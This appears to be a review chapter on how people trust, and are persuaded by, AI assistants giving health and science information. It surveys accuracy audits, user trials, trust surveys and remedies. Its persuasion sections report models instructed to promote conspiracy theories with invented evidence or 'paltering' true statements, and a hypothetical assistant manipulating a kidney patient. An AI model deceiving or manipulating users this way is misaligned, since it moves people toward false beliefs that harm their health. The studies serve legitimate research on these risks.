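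Some researchers avoid both problems by using real searches. Luo, Cao and Ding (2026), in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, took 15 search terms about tight foreskin from Google Trends and entered them unchanged into GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot and Perplexity in July 2026. Two urologists rated the 60 answers. Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did much the same for a wrist injury and reached the conclusion in their title, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. Transparency and readability are not the same as accuracy, however, and large accuracy tests with ordinary questions and current models are still scarce.

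### When people use the models themselves

Testing an assistant on single questions, even realistic ones, leaves out the rest of the conversation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led them to choose it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

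The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with the models' answers in conversations with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right course of action, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

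Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Users also often failed to adopt a relevant condition when a model mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%, so they could apparently do little to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

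The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This experiment is a better guide to choosing between an assistant and a search engine than tests that give both tools a complete question, because real people had to decide what to type and what to believe. But all three models date from 2024, and the participants read about an invented patient. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so. A newer assistant that asks about missing symptoms and ends with one clear recommendation might also do better.

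Developers can't easily predict such failures without testing real users. Bean and colleagues gave the same models medical exam questions on the conditions in the scenarios, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while participants' success rates were below 20%. Using language models to play the patients didn't work well either. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results varied differently and matched the real results only weakly.

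Outside an experiment, it may be impossible to find out where a conversation went wrong. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide or the man hadn't mentioned that he planned to eat it.

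## Whether people trust assistants to the right degree

Trust in a source is calibrated when people trust it more where it is more often right. Researchers can test for this by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers and asking how confident they are in each. Asking how much people trust assistants in general is much less informative, because the right level of trust depends on how accurate the assistant is.

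Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two measures. The first, expected calibration error, compares people's confidence with the share of answers that are right. Researchers sort the answers into groups by how confident people were in them, and calculate

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|,

where N is the total number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in group m, conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in that group and acc(Bₘ) is the share that were right. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, that group's error is 20 points.

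The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), assesses discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A person can do well on calibration error and badly on AUC. In the earlier example of an assistant that was right on 630 of 700 questions, the user trusted every answer at 90%. Her calibration error is zero because 90% of the answers were right, but her AUC is 0.5 because she trusted right and wrong answers equally. If she trusted the answers on settled questions at 95% and those on recent studies at 60%, her AUC would rise to about 0.74, counting ties as half.

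### How much trust people report

In Pew's October 2025 survey, Pasquini and colleagues found that 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate. Another 58% called it somewhat accurate, and 23% not too or not at all accurate. Pew asked everyone who ever got health information this way, even rarely, a group that made up about 40% of adults.

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found what looks like much greater trust. In their December 2025 survey of 2,002 UK adults, 67% trusted language models at least somewhat for information about health, and 70% for information about climate change.

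The two results are closer than they look, because the UK figures include people who answered "somewhat" and Pew's 18% does not. Adding those answers raises Pew's figure to 76%. Among the UK respondents, 18% trusted language models "very much" on health, and 24% did on climate change. The match at 18% is partly a coincidence, since Pew combined the top two points of a five-point scale and the UK figure is the top point of a four-point scale.

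The surveys also had different kinds of respondents. Enock and Margetts asked everyone, including people who had never used a chatbot, which probably lowered their figures. But 93% of their respondents had tried one. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and warn that such a sample is likely to be more digitally engaged than the public. Because of all these differences, the surveys can't show whether people in one country trust chatbots more than people in the other.

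Findings from the UK and US both place trust in chatbots below trust in experts but above trust in news and social media. In the UK, people trusted language models less than experts and online search, but more than social media, newspapers and television. In the US, 65% of those who got health information from health care providers rated it highly accurate. The figure was 48% for major health websites, 18% for chatbots, 13% for news organisations and 7% for social media.

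People who use assistants more also tend to trust them more. Among Americans who often got health information from chatbots, 45% rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it less often. In the UK, the odds of trusting language models were three to five times as high for people who used them at least weekly as for everyone else. People who find the answers reliable may come back more often, or frequent use may make people more trusting whether or not the answers are good. A survey at a single point in time can't separate these explanations.

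Answers change again when people are asked about usefulness. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% called it unhelpful. A patient can reasonably doubt that an explanation of her lab results is entirely accurate and still find it helpful because it gives her questions for her doctor.

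None of these figures shows that people trust assistants too much or too little. "Somewhat accurate" may be a fair description of a system that is usually right but leaves out important warnings. Whether people can pick out the bad answers matters more, and many doubt they can. Half of US adults told Pew that it was at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information from any source was accurate.

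### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people trust assistants to the right degree. In their first experiment, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each of the 122 participants then read 40 answers with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

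The participants were only slightly better than chance at judging which answers were correct, with an average AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for each model. Confidence scores calculated from the probabilities that each model assigned to possible answers were considerably more accurate, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations did not convey to readers.

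People also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 55% right, and anyone used to better performance would have seemed overconfident in them. People's poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because the wide range of confidence should have made doubtful answers easier to spot.

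All three models are now old, but Zyskind found a similar gap between judgments and written answers in models from 2026. Better models may make fewer mistakes without making the rest easier for readers to detect.

### What changes trust when accuracy stays the same

People's trust depends partly on who seems to be speaking. In February 2024, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 German adults a correct explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen (*AI talking science*). Some participants read that it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and others that it came from a professor. On seven-point scales, the professor scored 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The information scored 5.38 for credibility when attributed to the professor and 4.96 when attributed to the chatbot.

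The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought people see machines as free of human bias, but participants rated the professor as more objective too. Since the text was correct, participants believed accurate information slightly less when it came from the chatbot. The same caution would have helped them if the text had been wrong. The experiment didn't include incorrect text, so it can't show whether people would also have trusted a professor's mistakes more than a chatbot's.

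Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a similar comparison with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including vaccine schedules and climate change. On average, people trusted the same text less and were less willing to share it when they believed AI had written it. The difference in trust did not hold up in one of their statistical checks, though the difference in sharing did.

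A conversational manner can lead people to trust chatbots too readily. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify*, and McVerry (2026) describes their experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Each of 477 people asked one question of what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It always gave false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who received the more conversational version found the false information more credible.

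The German experiment found something similar with true information. Participants trusted an explanation more when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once. This was true for both the professor and the chatbot. Most assistants present their answers gradually.

Longer explanations also made people more confident in an assistant's answers, but no better at telling which were right. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations in a second experiment, with 179 people. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

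Meaningless numbers can affect how much people trust an answer. Li and Aral showed some participants the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful, but picked the percentages at random, from 65–95% for some answers and 5–35% for others. People trusted answers with low percentages less.

### Remedies that lower trust and remedies that sharpen it

A remedy can reduce the number of false answers people believe by making them believe fewer answers of every kind, true ones included. Suppose a user reads 100 answers, 80 of them right, and believes 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The table compares a warning that lowers both figures to 60% with a check that exposes every wrong answer but that she uses only half the time.

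| | Right answers believed (of 80) | Wrong answers believed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 18 |
| General warning | 48 | 12 |
| Check, used half the time | 72 | 9 |

The warning stops her from believing 6 false answers and 24 true ones. Of the answers she still believes, 80% are right, the same as before. With the check, that share rises to 89%. Both remedies would look successful in an experiment that showed people only false answers, and an experiment that measured only general trust would not detect the difference between them.

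**Disclaimers and warnings.** Many people don't notice a disclaimer. In October 2023, before their comparison with the professor, Greussing and colleagues gave 508 people the same sunscreen information from a chatbot. Half also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The notice didn't meaningfully change how much people trusted the chatbot or believed the information. Of all participants, 55% failed a check of what they remembered about the chatbot's sources, but excluding them didn't change the result.

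More detailed warnings lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of their 500 US participants a series of cards, each explaining a risk of language models with an example of a bad answer. The rest saw only a standard line saying that AI can make mistakes. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who didn't. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

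The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, too small a difference to rule out chance. Several participants wrote that they would now check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One participant concluded that AI couldn't be trusted.

However, confidence in a decision is a poor guide to its quality. Without the cards, the people who knew least about how language models work trusted them most and were also the most confident about when to rely on them. If the cards made some of these people less confident, that may have been an improvement. Zhou and colleagues can't tell whether it was, because they didn't ask participants to separate good answers from bad ones. There is some evidence that the cards' effect was selective, since they moved people towards ordinary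 search for medical questions but not for emotional companionship.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides a better test because its 400 participants received both good and bad advice. Participants answered difficult questions on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some questions were logic problems from a law school admission test, and others asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The researchers counted reliance as appropriate if people followed the advice when it was better than their own answer and kept their own answer when the advice was worse.

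Researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. These generally made people less likely to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on logic problems. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

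Bo and colleagues chose logic problems that anyone could reason about. A disclaimer that prompts someone to reread such a problem may help her find the flaw in the advice, but a layperson can't tell whether an answer about potassium is true by rereading it. Disclaimers may therefore help less with science questions than they did with logic problems.

Lower trust can also spread to good sources. In *Generative AI Decreases Believability*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that people were slightly inclined to judge online news false. They warned that careless teaching about generative AI could further weaken belief in genuine news.

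Li and Aral found that adding references with links made people trust AI answers more, and that broken or invented links raised trust about as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and varied by topic. Links did not significantly raise trust in the answers about vaccine schedules or climate change.

Links can therefore help people judge an answer only if they open them and read the pages. People who saw answers with links clicked more and spent more time on the results, but evidently not enough for the bad links to lower average trust. The answers were the same with good and bad links, so the experiment doesn't show that links made people believe false answers. Even someone who reads the source carefully learns mainly whether the answer is faithful to it, and in Agnoli and colleagues' test of AI Overviews, faithfulness was almost no guide to accuracy.

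**Stated uncertainty.** Steyvers and colleagues had language models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. To simulate an honest assistant, they then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Of the remedies tested directly on right and wrong answers, this one has the best evidence that it helps people judge which answers to trust.

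But it did not lead people to better answers on the exam questions. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. When they overruled GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone at home who reads "I am not sure" could look for a guideline or ask a pharmacist, so she might benefit more than the participants did. She would be worse off if the model was confidently wrong, because wording that matched its confidence would make the mistake more convincing.

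Coloured highlighting has worked less well than plain words. Li and Aral highlighted text in orange where the model was uncertain, and for some answers also in green where it was confident. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. They conclude that showing a model's confidence reduces trust whether it is high or low, but no participants saw green alone, so the experiment didn't test high confidence separately.

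Bo and colleagues found in their experiment that highlighting changed people's reliance less than the other two remedies did. They point out that highlighting shows the model's uncertainty about each token, which readers may mistake for uncertainty about the claim. For example, the model's uncertainty may be about whether to use "lowers" or "reduces", not about whether blood pressure falls.

Liao and Sundar gave two groups of participants a button for checking whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer. One group had to click it before continuing, while the other could choose whether to click. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

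The icon's failure is consistent with the weak results for brief disclaimers. The buttons are more promising, because checking a particular answer could lower trust in a false claim and raise it in a true one. But the chatbot in this experiment gave only false information, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result. People who choose to check may also already be more sceptical, although that can't explain an effect among those who had to click.

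Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with true answers as well to find out whether such a tool helps people tell true answers from false ones. They would also need to test the tool's accuracy, since a button that wrongly confirmed the claim about ginger would give the user a new reason to believe it. A compulsory check would reach everyone, but people may resent the delay if they have to click for every answer. An assistant could instead require the check only when its confidence is low, which would combine the check with the kind of information that helped Steyvers and colleagues' participants.

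## Whether assistants move beliefs toward the evidence

Someone may doubt AI assistants in general and still change her mind after talking to one. The change is an improvement only if it brings her belief closer to what the evidence supports. Measures of trust can't show whether it did, so researchers have to record what people believe before and after a conversation and compare both with the evidence.

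### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose a woman with failing kidneys asks an assistant about a potassium-based salt substitute. The assistant informs her if it gives her the true and relevant facts, whichever conclusion they lead her to. It persuades her if it argues for a particular conclusion, such as that she should avoid the substitute. Persuasion isn't objectionable in itself, since a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can argue from sound evidence alone. The assistant manipulates her if it changes her mind by means that would work just as well if the conclusion were false, such as invented trials or flattery.

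An assistant can also manipulate her with true statements. It might say that the substitute lowered blood pressure in a randomised trial, that potassium is an essential nutrient, and that bananas contain it too. She could easily conclude that the substitute is safe for her.

Even when an assistant gives a user true reasons for a belief, the belief is warranted only if she also has good reason to think the assistant hasn't left out a fact that would change the conclusion. If she can check a reason herself, it supports her belief no matter who gave it to her. If she can't, how well it supports her belief depends on how good her reasons are for relying on the assistant.

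### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can move people toward the truth comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The 2,190 participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which took about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the theory and responded to each person's evidence. The control group talked to it about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

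In the first experiment, in January 2024, belief in the chosen theory fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of the treatment group no longer thought the theory was more likely true than false, compared with 2% of the control group. A second experiment gave similar results. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again two months later, the effect had not shrunk. Belief fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though by less.

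A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the MK Ultra experiments, and the conversation didn't significantly reduce their belief in it. These participants made up only 1.2% of cases, so the estimate is very imprecise, but the effect on them differed significantly from the effect on everyone else. If the model had talked people out of true beliefs just as easily, its success with false ones would be much less reassuring.

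People don't seem to have changed their minds merely because the source was an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognisable as AI. What people think of the source still matters somewhat. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and persuaded fewer people when they thought it was politically biased.

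### The same method used to mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether conversations with an AI model can also make beliefs less accurate in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in three of the experiments, and in the other they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

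The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and how many of a model's supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, truthful arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
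| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o had permission to lie, it raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it. The safeguards in the standard version made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers asked it to. GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers have since released successors to all of these models, so the results show what is possible rather than how current assistants behave.

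Large shifts in belief toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory convinced many people that it might be true, while arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

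Participants in that experiment also liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. They had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued against those theories was bound to seem more combative. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the other conversations.

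That difference in trust is small, and in the second experiment it could have been due to chance. When Costello and colleagues analyzed all four experiments together, trust and ratings were higher after the model argued against the theory, which conflicts with their abstract. The evidence that people trust a misleading model more is therefore weak, but misleading people did not noticeably reduce their trust in it.

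Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. But this correction came within minutes and answered the exact claims each person had heard, whereas news of a retraction may reach readers months later, if at all.

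Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut its ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds but barely changed its ability to argue against one. In 15% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, and it often presented evidence against the theory instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as the standard model.

The assistant could still mislead people with facts. In each of the first three experiments, the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 12 points. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately might find nothing wrong.

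People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the model argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points after a model argued for it.

### What a convincing case is worth

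Participants couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether the model had been instructed to mislead them. In the first three experiments, the models made an average of 35 claims in a conversation that typically lasted five to six minutes, far more than participants could check.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a convincing case should change her mind. Let T mean that the theory is true, and C that the assistant makes a convincing case for it. Then

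P(T | C) / P(not T | C) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(C | T) / P(C | not T)].

If the assistant would make an equally convincing case whether or not the theory was true, the last ratio is 1 and she should not change her mind. If it instead always argues for true theories when asked but, like GPT-5.2, argues for false ones only 21.4% of the time, the ratio is about 4.7, and someone who started out 50% confident in the theory should become about 82% confident.

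The ratio depends on how the assistant behaves in general, which a user can't learn from one conversation. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo talked people out of false theories. It mostly told the truth, though few of them could have known that. Under Sosa's conditions for relying on an instrument, the model was reliable enough, but they had little basis for assuming so. Their new beliefs were therefore more accurate but only partly warranted, except where they could judge an argument for themselves.

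Experience with an assistant helps people judge how much to trust it only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discuss five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong.

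Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard two-option questions, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument. Someone who asks about a new trial of a salt substitute is in much the same position.

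### More claims and more errors

A model can become less accurate as it becomes more persuasive, even if nobody tells it to lie. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly using another language model whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

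Giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The most persuasive models became less accurate when they used more facts. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

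The fall in accuracy also understates the increase in errors that participants read. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the fact-heavy strategy and fewer than 10 without it. A participant would therefore have read roughly ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

The false claims don't appear to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion depended on how many claims a model made, and inaccurate claims had no extra effect. The table above is consistent with this, since Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 but raised belief at least as much. Models may make false claims because they run out of well-supported facts and use weaker ones instead.

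Accuracy does not have to fall as persuasion rises. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on examples of persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. Most of the issues were matters of political opinion, with no scientific answer for people to move toward. In science too, an answer may persuade people because it contains many specific facts, even when some of them are wrong.

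### Chatbots and written advice on the HPV vaccine

In Costello and colleagues' 2024 study, the control group received no information about their theories. Someone worried about a vaccine can read a public health website, so a chatbot is useful to her only if it does something the website doesn't. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026).

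*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. Between March and May 2025, the trial recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children were old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. Parents were randomly assigned to receive no message, read government health material for at least three minutes, or talk to GPT-4o for three minutes. One version of the chatbot answered at its usual length, and another gave short, conversational replies.

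Parents then rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year. Compared with no message, the written material raised their ratings by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the written material still had an effect. None of the three increased the share of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

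Inaccurate answers probably don't explain why the chatbots did no better. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier analysis of 930 of the parents. In that analysis, a clinician reviewed 50 chatbot replies that an automated check had marked as rich in evidence, and judged all of them accurate. The researchers had also given the chatbots each parent's main reason for hesitating, so the chatbots could address it.

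The amount of information may matter more than whether it comes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, which seems to contradict the HPV trial. But the government material in that trial was about 600 words or longer, and the chatbots wrote about as much on average. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a good leaflet should work about as well as a chatbot that gives a similar number of them.

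Chatbots did better in two other HPV trials. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Chinese parents given two weeks of access to a chatbot based on GPT-4 were almost four times as likely as those who received nothing to have their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. Sehgal and colleagues also describe a US trial in which GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions by about 4 points more than a brochure did, but those parents spent an average of 12 minutes with the chatbot and had to spend only one with the brochure.

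The Penn trial may have overstated how well the written material works, because parents had to keep the page open for three minutes and many would close it sooner at home. On average, parents chose to spend 70 seconds longer with the usual chatbot than with the written material, so a chatbot might still help by holding the attention of people who wouldn't read a leaflet.

### Who believes ChatGPT about climate change

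A correct answer can't change the beliefs of someone who dismisses it. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) asked US adults to use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then rate the credibility of the claims and of ChatGPT's responses. Credibility ratings depended mainly on the participants, and were higher among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger. After accounting for these differences, Wang found that positive wording and richer content were also associated with higher ratings.

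These results suggest that assistants may have the most trouble convincing the people whose beliefs are furthest from the evidence. But judging an answer by prior views is not always a bias, since someone who knows what climate scientists have concluded has good reason to find an answer more credible when it agrees with them. A low credibility rating also doesn't show that a person's belief stayed the same. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, even people with little trust in AI changed their minds somewhat, though less than people with more trust in it.

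### Vaccine myths among people who use AI for health

Outside experiments, people choose whether to use an assistant and what to ask it, so its effects are much harder to identify. In its May 2026 poll, KFF asked about the false claim that measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Among people who used AI for health information at least weekly, 35% said the claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 20% of those who never used AI for this purpose. Weekly users were also more likely to believe other myths about measles and mRNA vaccines.

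At least four explanations fit these figures:

- People who already doubt vaccines may turn to AI because they distrust doctors, which is a form of selection.
- Another factor, such as heavy use of social media, may lead people both to use AI for health and to believe the myth. This is confounding.
- People who suspect a link may ask leading questions, such as why vaccines cause autism, and get answers that go along with them.
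- Assistants' answers to ordinary questions may make the myth seem more believable.

The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit were most accurate on vaccines and cancer, which gives some reason to doubt the last explanation. KFF asked people how often they used AI for health information and advice in general, so some of the weekly users may never have asked it about a vaccine.

The gap remained statistically significant when KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026), a news release about the poll, also lists insurance status as a control. Neither account lists social media use or the lack of a trusted provider as a control for the AI gap, although KFF found that both were associated with belief in vaccine myths.

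Neither factor could easily explain the whole gap alone. Among people without a trusted provider, 39% thought the autism claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 24% of those with one. For this difference to produce the 35% rate among weekly AI users, almost three-quarters of them would have to lack a trusted provider, compared with 16% of all adults. The rate among people who used social media for health at least weekly was 37%, so nearly all weekly AI users would have to get health information from social media too. A combination of factors could explain more of the gap, and none of the controls KFF names measures what people thought about vaccines before they started using AI.

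Trends over time don't settle the question either. Weekly use of AI for health rose from 13% in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, while KFF saw no notable change in belief in the autism myth. But even if AI caused the entire 15-point gap, the increase in use would raise belief among all adults by only about one point, well within the poll's margin of error. AI could also have reduced belief among its users without closing the gap. If 40% of weekly users had believed the myth before they used AI and 35% believed it afterwards, they would still be 15 points above non-users.

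A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could recruit adults who rarely use AI for health, record their beliefs about vaccines, and encourage a randomly chosen half to ask an assistant any vaccine questions they have over three months. On average, the two groups would start with the same doubts, social media habits and access to doctors, so selection and confounding couldn't explain a later difference between them.

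Some people would ignore the encouragement, and some in the other group would ask an assistant anyway. Researchers could allow for this by calculating

effect of asking = (difference in average belief between the groups) / (difference in the share who asked).

Suppose 60% of the encouraged group and 20% of the other group asked an assistant, and belief in the myth was 2 points lower in the encouraged group. Dividing 2 points by the 0.4 difference in asking rates would give an estimated fall of 5 points among people who asked because of the encouragement. This assumes that the encouragement affected beliefs only by getting people to ask.

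To find out whether leading questions matter, researchers could randomly divide the encouraged group again. Half would send their questions as typed, while software would reword the other half's questions neutrally before the assistant received them. If belief in the myth rose only among people whose questions were not reworded, the wording would be the cause. The experiment should also include a group that reads a public health page, because an assistant could reduce belief in the myth but reduce it less than the page does.

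## How errors are corrected, and where correction stops

The myth that MMR vaccines cause autism goes back to a paper that *The Lancet* published in 1998 and retracted in 2010. The retraction was not enough to end the belief, which many of the Americans in KFF's May 2026 poll still held.

Suppose a statistician discovers that the salt researchers mistyped many of the blood pressure readings, and that the benefit disappears once the readings are right. Correction is a chain of events that starts with this discovery:

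1. Someone finds the error.
2. The journal publishes a notice.
3. Databases of scientific papers record the notice.
4. An assistant's search finds the notice, or a copy of the paper with a warning on it.
5. Developers train a new model on text that includes the correction.
6. The assistant's answer about salt substitutes changes.
7. Someone tells the people who heard the old answer.

Either the fourth or the fifth step can produce a new answer, since a search can bring in the correction without changing the model's weights. An assistant is faster than a newspaper or textbook at some steps and slower at others.

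| Step | Newspaper or textbook | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the error | Depends on researchers and readers | Depends on the same people |
| Picking up the notice | An editor has to hear about it | A search can find it within days, if the paper carries a label |
| Changing the stored text | Minutes for a web page, years for a textbook | Months, because it takes a new model |
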